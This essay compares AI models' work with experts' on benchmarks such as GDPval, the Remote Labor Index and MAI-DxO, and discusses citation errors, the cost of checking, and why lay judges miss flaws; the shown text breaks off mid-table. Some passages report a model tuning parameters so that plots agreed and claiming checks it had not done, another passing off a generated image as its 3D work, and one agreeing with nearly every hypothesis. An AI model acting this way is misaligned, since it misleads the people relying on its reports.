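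For 220 of these tasks, other specialists in the same occupation ranked the deliverables blind and explained their choices. A single comparison took over an hour on average. The headline number is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties with the professional's. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, writes out the same rule: a win or a tie counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the score is the average. (It used a language model as the judge, so its scores belong in a separate column from the specialists' verdicts.)

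Because this score counts ties as wins, parity is slightly above 50%. If two equally good accountants tied in 10% of comparisons, each would win 45% and score 55%.

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38.8% and the older GPT-4o scored 12.4%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. So on tasks like these, specialists who don't know the source now usually find a model's work at least as good as a colleague's.

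Two specialists looking at the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, so in the other 29% the verdict depended on which one OpenAI asked. Some of this disagreement is ordinary taste, but appearance also affects verdicts. In the first results, Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and slide layout and won more comparisons than GPT-5, though GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. Clear layout does make a spreadsheet better, but judges notice it first, and they may need more than an hour to find a wrong total.

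### Whole projects and paying clients

Models compare much less favourably with experts on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built it from paid jobs that freelancers had completed (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork supplied the material, and the organisers kept 240 of 550 projects. Half of these took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The projects include 3D models, architectural drawings, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps.

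Three evaluators each compare the model's work with the freelancer's, knowing which is which, and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as meeting the brief at least as well. A project passes if most of them say yes. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The 94.4% agreement between evaluators that Scale Labs report is less impressive than it sounds next to GDPval's 71%. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree 94.2% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Most of the early failures were probably obvious, though.

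These are some of the scores, including the three that the Center for AI Safety published in July 2026 and that still lead the table:

| Model or agent | Projects accepted |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

(Early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. As The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains, evaluators had judged only 218 of its projects when the US government restricted access to the model.)

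The rise since launch is more than sixfold, but some of it comes from a better set-up. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later set-up with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, a budget of $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves the work or the budget runs out. A customer who types the brief into a chatbot therefore shouldn't expect 15.8%.

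GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval tasks but only 2.5% of these freelance projects. Both tests give credit for equalling the professional, so the scoring standard can't explain much of the gap, and the difference in tasks explains more. GDPval asks mostly for documents, slides and spreadsheets, and supplies the files they need, while a freelance project may require a working 3D model and an animation that stays in time with a voiceover. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reached a similar conclusion by comparing the two tests' early results. Calling a model "expert-level" therefore means little without specifying the type of work.

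A client also can't guess from the size of a job whether a model will manage it, because on these projects the models' success rate doesn't fall as the human completion time rises. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, but they still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

At launch, evaluators judged 45.6% of the failed projects to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete, and they found technical problems such as corrupt or empty files in 17.6%. A project could fail in more than one way. A non-expert could notice many of these faults, such as an animated advertisement that stops halfway through.

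Newer models fail in ways that are harder to see. Fable 5's version of an engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, and only a closer look showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5's work on a bathroom redesign was worse. The brief asked for photorealistic pictures of the new room, and GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive one, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen. A homeowner who saw only the picture would have been pleased. To discover the problem, they would have had to open the 3D file in the right software and know what a sound 3D model looks like.

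FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, is a similar test for software. The maintainers of real open-source projects decide whether they would merge a model's changes into their code. They can refuse code that runs and passes its tests, and any single blocking fault reduces the score for that task to zero. IT之家 reports that the best model with publicly released weights scored 28% in October 2026.

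### Diagnosis against physicians

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several copies of a language model to work like a panel of doctors. One copy asks the patient questions, another orders tests, and another challenges the others. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% and physicians 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

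The test used written case files instead of live patients. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which reports an earlier round of the work, describes the procedure. The doctor or the system starts with a short description of the case, then asks questions or orders tests. Another language model, called the Gatekeeper, holds the full record and reveals a finding only on request. This is harder and more like medicine than diagnosing from a complete file, because a doctor who doesn't order the scan won't see the tumour. But everything happens in writing, so a physician can't notice that the patient's face is grey. The Gatekeeper may also make up an answer when the record doesn't contain one, as Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) points out.

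The physicians who scored 36% were generalists working alone, with reference materials. Hard cases of this kind normally go to specialists or whole teams, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the study included neither, so it doesn't show how the system would compare with them. Access to reference materials also seems to have mattered. The system was four times as accurate as physicians in the 2025 version, when they had no references, and 2.3 times as accurate in the new study.

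Most of the skill comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the hard cases right. Adding Microsoft's panel raised that by about four points and cut the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 a case. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports a larger gain for GPT-5.5, from 72% to almost 87%. The panel made hardly any difference on the emergency cases, where GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it.

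The answer key had errors here too. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses, or 18%. If the unreviewed records were wrong as often, and by enough to change the marking, a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82% against the uncorrected key. GPT-5.5's 85% would then mean it sometimes agreed with the hospital's mistakes. The other records may have had fewer errors, or many of the corrections may have been small. Either way, a gap of two or three points between systems near the top of this test means very little. The gap of more than 30 points between the system and the generalists is much too large for a faulty key to explain.

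### Choosing experiments against researchers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well participants decide what experiment to run next. Nobody can write an answer key for that question, so Jaffe and Sherburn had the proposed experiments run. They wrote eight open-ended machine learning problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Participants only described experiments. The same coding agent wrote the programs for everyone and ran them on a single high-end AI chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn scored every solution on data that the participants never saw.

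Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the researchers to read up on their problem beforehand and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best human attempt at each problem was the baseline. If that person needed 40 hours of chip time to reach some score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier on that problem is 2.

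Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was probably better than the best of the recruited experts. A run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, but its interval of 0.76 to 3.81 is too wide to show whether it was better or worse than the experts. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

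This test hardly needs an expert judge, since the hidden data settle who did better. That makes the result unusually solid, and also limits it to problems where such data exist. Jaffe and Sherburn tried hiding the scoring rule on four of the problems, which is closer to ordinary research, and the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. (With only four problems, this could be chance.)

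The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest human participants first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely took the basic precaution of repeating an experiment with a different random seed, and someone reading only the final write-up might not notice the omission.

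The evidence favours people over models at choosing which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced AI safety researchers compare pairs of research proposals, then asked models to predict their preferences. Fable 5 predicted correctly on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025 and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Neither test shows that the models' choices would have led to worse research, because the tests measure agreement with researchers' opinions and published work, not the quality of the resulting research.

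### Average quality and reliability

Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 is an average over problems on which the results varied widely, so it may differ greatly from the result on any one problem. The average is a geometric mean, so a system that was 10.6 times as efficient as the experts on half the problems and half as efficient on the rest would also get 2.3 (√(10.6 × 0.5) ≈ 2.3).

Nearly all the headline scores above measure average quality, which is how good a system's work is over many tasks. Reliability is how rarely a single piece of its work is worse than the user can tolerate. A system can have excellent average quality and still be too unreliable to use unsupervised.

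A win rate is especially bad at showing this, since it counts a narrow loss and a disaster as the same thing. Suppose that a system and a specialist each do 1,000 tasks, and a blind judge prefers the system's work in 800 of them. The figures are invented:

| What happens | Tasks | Effect of using the system each time |
|---|---|---|
| System's work is somewhat better | 795 | gains $200 |
| System's work is somewhat worse | 170 | loses $200 |
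| Specialist's work is disastrous | 5 | avoids a disaster |
| System's work is disastrous | 30 | causes a disaster |

The ordinary tasks bring a net gain of 625 × $200, or $125,000, but the system also causes 25 more disasters than it avoids. If each disaster costs $5,000, the losses cancel out the gain exactly. If each costs $50,000, using the system loses more than $1.1 million, even though it won 80% of the comparisons.

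The system is the better choice for a marketing leaflet, where the worst outcome is probably a wasted afternoon, but plainly not for a drug dose. The risk also grows with repeated use. If each use carries a 3% chance of disaster, somebody who relies on the system 20 times has a 46% chance of at least one.

All this assumes that no one catches the 30 disasters. A specialist who reads the work before using it may spot most of them and keep nearly all of the gain, which makes the system far more valuable to a specialist than to a layperson.

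GDPval has the most direct evidence on catastrophic failures. Patwardhan and her co-authors had specialists rate how bad GPT-5's work was on tasks it had lost. The specialists rated most of it usable or merely below par, but about 29% bad or catastrophic. About 3% was catastrophic, a category for things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so its work was catastrophic on a little under 2% of all tasks, or roughly one in 55. If the same share held for a model that lost only 17%, the rate would be about one in 200. The share might not hold, because a model can improve by fixing its small faults first, which would make a larger share of its remaining losses serious. A fair comparison would also need the specialists' own rate of catastrophic work, which isn't zero.

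The other studies give less information about how much harm the errors would do. The Remote Labor Index sorts failures by type but not by damage, and some failures, such as a rejected logo, would harm nobody. Microsoft's system got about 51 of the 304 hard cases wrong, and the accuracy score counts every error equally, whether the missed disease was minor or quickly fatal. The study didn't test whether treatment would have been safe or how patients would have fared. Microsoft now plans to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where independent physicians will also assess the patients.

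Rare failures are also hard to measure with tests this small. If a model did all 220 of the expert-graded GDPval tasks without a disastrous failure, its true rate of such failures could still be as high as 1.4%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tasks without a disastrous failure. At more than an hour per comparison, specialists would need over 3,000 hours to grade one model, and its successor would probably be released before they finished.

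## What experts find when they check, and what checking costs

Test scores show how often a model's work falls short, but an expert has to read the work to find out how. Experts have done this for a dissertation, scientific answers, physics papers and consultants' reports, and they mostly describe the same few faults. A checker can find some of these faults in seconds, but others take a leading specialist hours.

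### A dissertation in four days

In February 2025 Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, tried to produce a whole doctoral dissertation with Deep Research, a new OpenAI tool that searched the web and wrote up what it found. He describes the attempt in *Can AI write your PhD dissertation for you?*, published in his newsletter, Future of Being Human. His question was whether humanity can survive a "polycrisis", meaning environmental, political and technological crises that make one another worse. The topic suited the tool because it needed only reading, reasoning and web searches.

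His first two attempts, each with a single prompt, failed because the tool did only enough research for a report of 10 to 20 pages. He then had Deep Research do the background research and write a roadmap with a chapter outline, and he included that plan with each request for a chapter. Apart from the questions, he contributed only light prompts and a bit of editing. He had 400 pages four days after he started.

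Maynard was impressed and rather alarmed. He wrote that the text wasn't yet a PhD dissertation, but that in some respects it had more depth, breadth and insight than many that people write. He also found serious faults. Deep Research was "really lousy" at citations and bibliographies. It used whatever it found on easily accessible websites instead of primary sources, and at one point relied on the reader-review site Goodreads. The text was repetitive, much of it wasn't original, and he doubted that a single argument ran through it. He also wasn't sure how far to trust the way the tool chose and weighed its sources.

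That last doubt matters most, and he could hardly have settled it in the time. Reading 400 pages at two minutes a page takes over 13 hours, and looking up the sources would take much longer. Most of the faults he listed are ones that show on a first reading. To judge originality he turned to Deep Research itself, which gave the dissertation about 70% and explained that earlier scholars had already discussed many of its core ideas. (It is hard to know what 70% originality would mean.)

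All this has since changed. Maynard had to carry the outline from prompt to prompt, but when the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz had Claude Opus 4.5 write a physics paper in December 2025, the model worked through a plan of 102 tasks and kept its own notes in files. Models can also produce original results. The Decoder describes a test by Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, who asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to improve a known bound. It produced a first improvement in under 17 minutes. Rajagopal, the mathematician whose work it had built on, found this correct but routine. Gowers then asked for a much stronger bound, and the model improved it from exponential to polynomial and wrote a preprint. Rajagopal, who was well placed to judge that result, considered it almost certainly correct.

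### Five kinds of fault

The most detailed catalogue of faults is in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Minnesota and NASA's Langley Research Center. The researchers had scientists judge language models' answers to questions about their own papers.

In the first phase of the work, two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the answers. With a model developer, a specialist in human-computer interaction and a third scientist, they sorted the errors into 20 patterns in seven categories. In the second phase, ten more scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each wrote 12 questions about three of their papers. They read the answers while thinking aloud, first without guidance and then with a checklist of 34 questions based on the error patterns.

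The study used Mixtral 8x7B, a small model from 2023, with a search step that fetched passages from the papers. Newer models almost certainly make fewer of these errors, but the study is still useful because it describes the kinds of error and what the experts noticed and missed.

Invented references are the best-known fault. Mixtral made up authors, journal names and identifiers, and it cited page 13 of a ten-page article. Anyone can catch these errors by looking up the reference, even without knowing the subject.

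Sometimes the reference is real but doesn't support the claim. When Mixtral had several papers to work from, it sometimes attributed a technique from one paper to the experiments in another. To catch this error, a checker has to open the source, find the right passage and understand it.

Conflated concepts are harder for an outsider to spot. When one of the scientists asked what a diffractive optic is, Mixtral answered that it alters light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. All four are real processes, but a diffractive optic works by diffraction. In another answer, Mixtral expanded BVI, which stands for blade-vortex interaction, as "Boundary Value Problem" and then explained the wrong kind of noise source. The explanation was consistent with that mistake, so it might well have convinced someone from another field.

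Omissions are worse in one way, because they leave the reader nothing to look up. When asked about the main limitations of a modelling approach, Mixtral discussed computational efficiency and complexity but left out the paper's central point, that the number of combinations grows exponentially. The experts worried that people who hadn't read a paper closely would never know that an answer had ignored an important section. An answer can also be entirely accurate without answering the question. One expert asked how diffractive optics are made and instead got an accurate account of their properties and uses.

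Maynard suspected weak judgement of sources in his dissertation. A medical report could cite only real, relevant references and still rely on a press release when a large clinical trial exists. To notice this, a reader has to know which sources the field trusts and roughly what it has published.

### How often references are invented

Researchers have good large-scale measurements of only one of these faults, invented references, because a computer can detect them without understanding the text. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an early count by Walters and Wilder, in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated.

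Those figures describe what models wrote, before any author could check it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many invented references ended up in papers. They looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in two large academic databases and then, if necessary, in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of odd formatting or an obscure publisher. The failure rate was stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so they treated that rate as ordinary error and counted only later failures above it as invented.

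By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, the main online archive for new papers in physics, mathematics and computer science. It was 0.21% on bioRxiv, a similar archive for biology, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of peer-reviewed biomedical papers. Zhao and his co-authors estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

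Most of these references were spread across many papers that otherwise looked sound, with only a few in each, so spot checks can easily miss them. If a paper has 40 references and two are invented, a reader who looks up three at random has an 85% chance of picking only real ones.

The people whose job is to check papers missed most of the invented references. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, though moderators don't systematically audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv papers to the versions that journals later published, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Goldman reports that the detection company GPTZero found more than 100 invented citations in papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a top AI conference (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research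 papers*).

Even looking up a reference is becoming less reliable. Once a paper with an invented reference is online, Google Scholar may list the invented work as one that other papers cite. Zhao and his co-authors accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so their count of invented references would miss any that had spread to several papers.

Automatic filters can still remove many of these references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten models and found that only 16.5% were accurate. Among citations that at least three models agreed on, 95.6% were accurate. But models probably agree mostly on famous papers, so this filter may also remove obscure studies that a specialist would want. Zhao and his co-authors found a similar bias towards prominent authors among the real references in papers that also contained invented ones.

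Their data end in August 2025, and models with better search have appeared since. But invented references were still rising at that point, and Zhao and his co-authors think real references cited for claims they don't support are the more common problem.

### The KPMG report

KPMG International, which coordinates one of the four largest accounting and consulting groups, published a report on customer service and AI agents in October 2025. It withdrew the report in 2026, after GPTZero had checked all 45 citations. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published that June, reports that only five are accurate. Another 28 point to a real source but have a reworded title or another error. The remaining 12 are too vague or flawed to trace.

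A wrong title might matter less if the source supported the claim. GPTZero's investigators checked this for the 33 sources they could identify and found that twelve fully supported the claim, seven partly supported it and 14 didn't support it. Only one of the twelve fully supportive sources was among the five that were cited accurately, and the other 11 had faulty citations. Checking whether the references were accurate would therefore have been almost no help in telling which claims were true.

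Many of the errors look like the work of a tool told to find examples of AI agents. KPMG wrote that the Austrian electricity company Verbund was using agents to run household appliances and car charging. KPMG's source, a press release about a Swedish start-up that Verbund's investment arm was funding, didn't mention AI agents. A source about the telecoms company KPN used "agents" to mean people. KPMG also claimed that East Japan Railway used AI agents to predict disruptions, citing a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

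GPTZero sells software for finding such errors, so it has an interest in making them look serious. But organisations that KPMG had written about confirmed the problem. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* says that the bank UBS, Transport for London, Switzerland's national railway and Britain's health service each complained to the *Financial Times* that KPMG had described their AI systems wrongly. These organisations knew what systems they had, but other readers had only the text and KPMG's name to go on, and several trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated the report's claims.

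The firm had rules that should have prevented this. A spokesperson told City AM (*KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*) that KPMG expects its people to validate content and verify sources when they use AI. GPTZero suspects that nobody did. KPMG still put its name on the report, and a client reading it could not tell whether anyone had checked it.

AB, a magazine for accountants, groups the KPMG case with similar ones at Deloitte and EY Canada. EY's report put the global market for loyalty points at over $200 billion, with 30–50% of the points unused. A few pages later, it put the unused points alone at over $200 billion, a contradiction that a reader could catch without knowing anything about loyalty points.

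### Saying yes to 719 hypotheses

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, tested whether ChatGPT can judge what the evidence supports, which counting bad citations doesn't show. They took 719 hypotheses from articles in nine business journals, asked ChatGPT ten times whether each one was true, and checked the answers against the published findings.

According to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, the researchers used the free versions of ChatGPT, so the results come from GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025. GPT-3.5 was already old by then, and GPT-5 mini is a smaller, cheaper relative of GPT-5. The results don't show what the best models of the time could do, let alone those of late 2026.

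GPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time and GPT-5 mini 80%. But GPT-5 mini was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had failed to support, because it labeled nearly every hypothesis true.

Together, the two figures imply that the 80% is weak evidence of skill. If a share *u* of the hypotheses were unsupported, the model could score at most 1 − 0.836*u*, even if it got every supported one right. It scored 0.80, so *u* can't be more than about 24%, and a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%. Cicek and his co-authors adjust for guessing by assuming that chance gives 50%, which turns the 80% into 60% and overstates the model's skill. Averaging its accuracy on supported and unsupported hypotheses gives at most 58%, where tossing a coin would give 50%.

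They advise managers to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Judging by their data, this would help only a little. GPT-5 mini was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. Someone who trusted only unanimous answers would still have been wrong on 16% of them, compared with 20% from asking once.

No human experts took the test, and guessing a study's result from its hypothesis is hard for people too. The bias towards "true" is still a serious fault in an adviser, because people often ask about an idea hoping it is right and are least likely to check a "yes".

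### Experts who checked every step

Other experts have got excellent work out of models by checking all of it. Toby Murray, a computer scientist who studies the mathematics of computer security, described one such project in The Conversation in March 2026. He developed his definitions and theorems in conversation with ChatGPT and checked them carefully for errors. Then he had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, translate the mathematics into a form that proof-checking software could verify step by step. The models also wrote programs to show the ideas worked in practice, and Murray checked that the programs matched the mathematics, as he would for a new student.

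Murray estimates that the equivalent of six weeks' full-time work produced research that would have taken a PhD student at least a year. That is almost nine times as fast, but it compares an experienced academic using AI with a student who is still learning. The student's year also trains a researcher. Murray thinks losing that training is the hidden danger, because somebody has to learn how to do the checking.

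Schwartz gives a fairer comparison, because he also estimates how long he would have taken by himself. His paper, about a particle physics calculation in which the standard approximations break down at one point, took two weeks with Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks it would have taken one to two years with a student, or three to five months alone, so the model made him roughly 6 to 11 times faster than he would have been alone.

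Anthropic published his account, and he is enthusiastic about the method, but he found many errors. Within days he had a draft that looked professional, with plots that matched expectations. When he read it properly, he found that the model had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree. On one plot, it had left out a source of uncertainty because the effect seemed too large, then smoothed the curve. It also wrote that it had verified results when it hadn't.

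The worst error was in the central formula, on which all the later results depended. The model had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz, who specialises in this area, didn't spot the mistake right away. He took hours to confirm what was wrong. After that, the model needed only a short instruction to derive the missing part and fix the formula.

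Schwartz had deliberately picked a calculation he was confident he could do himself, and Murray was also working in his own field. Their accounts show how much models can speed up people who already know how to do the work. Someone without that knowledge would have had no reason to question the professional-looking draft.

### The cost in hours

A simple model makes it possible to compare these ways of working. The total cost of a job is the hours spent on it, plus the chance that a serious error remains multiplied by the hours that the error would cost. The figures here are invented:

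| Who does the job | Hours spent | Chance of a serious error | Total if an error costs 100 hours | Total if an error costs 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 40 | 5% | 45 | 60 |
| Model, with an expert checking | 14 | 6% | 20 | 38 |
| Model, with a layperson checking | 14 | 24% | 38 | 110 |

When an error wastes fairly little time, a layperson using the model and an expert checking its work both do better than an expert working alone, but the layperson becomes by far the worst choice when an error wastes a lot of time. The layperson breaks even with the expert working alone at about 137 hours per error, where the 26 hours saved offset the 19% extra risk of an error. The expert checker's extra risk is only 1%, so using the model remains worthwhile until an error wastes 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

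Experts also charge more than laypeople. But at 400 hours per error, an expert's check prevents 72 more hours of expected losses than a layperson's, so it would be worth buying even if the expert's 14 hours cost six times as much as the layperson's.

Suppose 30% of the model's drafts contain a serious error, which means the expert in the table catches four out of five of them and the layperson catches one in five. If a better model makes serious errors in only 10% of its drafts, and the catch rates stay the same, the expert leaves an error 2% of the time and the layperson 8%. At 400 hours per error, the totals fall to 22 hours for the expert and 46 for the layperson. The layperson with a model now does better than the expert working alone, despite being no better at checking than before. But laypeople would need someone else's measurements to know that the new model was good enough, because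 their own checks miss most of the errors with either model.

### Whether checkers stay alert

The advantage of having an expert check drafts depends on how carefully the expert checks. If 30% of drafts contain errors and inattention lowers the share the expert catches from 80% to about 62%, the chance of a leftover error rises from 6% to 11.5%. At 400 hours per error, the total is then 60 hours, and the advantage over working alone is gone.

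The NASA study suggests how easily this could happen. The ten scientists knew their task was to find faults in answers about their own papers, and they carefully compared numbers and technical details with the originals. Yet only one set out to check the citations. Another noticed a faulty citation because it got the scientist's own name wrong. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave them the checklist, eight found citation errors, but the scientists found its 34 questions tiring.

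Better models may make the job harder in another way, because a checker will go longer without finding an error. OpenAI reported that 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were incorrect, or one in 125. At five minutes per claim, a checker would find an error about once every ten hours, and a report with 300 claims would take 25 hours to check, which is more than the 14 hours in the table. The checker therefore has to choose which claims to look up, and will probably choose the ones that look doubtful and miss errors that don't, such as an invented reference or Schwartz's wrong formula.

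This evidence shows that checkers miss things, but it doesn't show that they become less careful as models improve. Many journal reviewers probably didn't look up references before ChatGPT either. Researchers could test whether better models make checkers less careful by planting errors in good drafts, varying how often the errors occur, and measuring what share the checkers catch.

### More work than experts can check

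Even alert experts have limited time, and models are producing more and more for them to check. The theoretical computer scientist Prabhanjan Ananth told Scientific American that when somebody mentions an open problem, people now first see whether GPT can solve it.

An example from Google DeepMind shows why untested ideas accumulate. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Before they published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, DeepMind's AI agent for generating hypotheses. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with his team's answer ranked first. Penadés recognised it immediately because his laboratory had already done the work. Another laboratory would have had five plausible explanations to test, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report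 2026* (2026) notes that experiments remain expensive and slow.

ArXiv's moderators face a similar backlog. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, and moderators could restrict the few who went well beyond it. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month while it works out better rules.

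Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time (The Insider, 2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of that time. But a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so a team of five can still submit ten papers a month.

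ArXiv has also tried to make authors do more of the checking. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for anyone who submits AI-generated text without reviewing it properly. Moderators need incontrovertible evidence, such as invented references or a chatbot's comments left in the text (ETV Bharat, 2026). A ban on those grounds will catch careless authors, but not someone who corrects the references and leaves a wrong argument in place.

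## Why a less knowledgeable judge misses the errors

If a text's references have been corrected but its argument is still wrong, readers who don't know the subject can't find the error, so they have to judge the text by its other features. A language model can produce most of those features whether or not the argument is right.

### The signs of expertise

A lay reader usually judges a text by its fluency, organisation, confident tone, number of references and use of technical terms. These are sensible criteria when a person wrote the text. Someone who uses a field's vocabulary correctly for 30 pages has probably spent years in it, and few people would put weeks into a tidy report on a subject they didn't understand.

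How useful a sign of quality is depends on how much more often it occurs in sound work than in flawed work. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of sound reports by people have a full and orderly reference list, but only 30% of flawed ones do. Seeing such a list then triples the odds that the report is sound. Now suppose that a model's reports have one 99% of the time when they are sound and 98% of the time when they are flawed. Seeing the list then multiplies the odds by only 1.01, so it is almost no evidence that the report is sound, even though it looks the same as the list in a person's report.

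Models come close to the second case, since they learn the form of expert writing more thoroughly than the facts. A model can write like a specialist while getting the facts wrong, whereas a person has to learn the subject to write that way.

Readers use these signs anyway. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes three rounds in which people scored language models' answers. In every round, they judged dense answers with many references to be better, even when the references weren't credible or relevant. They still disagreed in the third round, which used a more analytical scoring scheme, and evaluators who gave the same score explained it differently.

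Academics also rated research as less competent when it was easier to read. In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, Armstrong (1980) asked 32 management faculty to rate the competence of research from its concluding passage. Each published passage also had an easier version with the same content, and two had a harder version. One passage scored 3.2 out of 7 in its easy version, 3.9 as published and 3.6 in its hard version.

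Armstrong saw this as modest evidence that obscure writing impresses people. But the harder versions scored slightly below the originals, so the faculty may instead have trusted prose that read like a normal journal article. A model can write in that style, or in a much plainer one if the reader prefers it.

### What a good-looking report is worth

Suppose a layperson and an expert each read the same 200 reports, 100 sound and 100 flawed. Both think 95 of the sound reports look good. The layperson also thinks 85 of the flawed ones look good, while the expert thinks only 20 do.

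| | Layperson | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reports that look good | 95 | 95 |
| Flawed reports that look good | 85 | 20 |
| Chance that a good-looking report is sound | 53% | 83% |
| Chance that a bad-looking report is flawed | 75% | 94% |

Of the 180 reports the layperson finds excellent, 95 are sound, which is 53%. For the expert, it is 95 out of 115, or 83%. The layperson already knew that a report had a 50% chance of being sound, so reading it and finding it excellent adds only three points. The layperson recognises sound work as well as the expert does. The whole difference comes from the flawed reports, of which the layperson finds 85 excellent and the expert 20.

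Adding more laypeople is a poor substitute for consulting an expert. Each layperson's approval multiplies the odds by 95/85, or about 1.12, while the expert's multiplies them by 4.75. Matching one expert would take 14 laypeople, all approving and all judging independently. Even 14 wouldn't be enough in practice, because real laypeople miss the same flaws for the same reason, so their judgments aren't independent.

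If 90% of the reports were sound to begin with, a report that looked good to the layperson would have a 91% chance of being sound. The layperson's approval would add only one percentage point to the estimate based on the system's record alone.

In *Sufficiently Advanced Sanity*, Yudkowsky quotes a story he wrote in 2004, in which a character explains how to recognise someone much saner than yourself. The character says that such a person would say some things that were surprisingly and obviously right and others that seemed bizarre, and that no crackpot could fake the first kind. Yudkowsky invites readers to find the error. The character has the reasoning backwards, because even if nearly every very sane person fits this description, most people who fit it may not be sane. One commenter on the post adds that the good parts are easy to fake, since anyone can copy them from somebody else and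 mix in nonsense.

### Picking the best-looking draft

Models make it easy to ask for many drafts and keep the best one. How much this helps depends on *r*, the correlation between how good the drafts look to the judge and how good they are. The judge ranks the drafts perfectly at *r* = 1 and does no better than chance at *r* = 0.

If both kinds of quality follow bell curves in the usual way, the best-looking of 16 drafts looks about 1.77 standard deviations better than the average draft. Its actual quality is on average only *r* times that far above the mean. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much the drafts typically differ.)

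| Number of drafts | How much better the best one looks | Actual gain at *r* = 0.3 | Actual gain at *r* = 0.9 |
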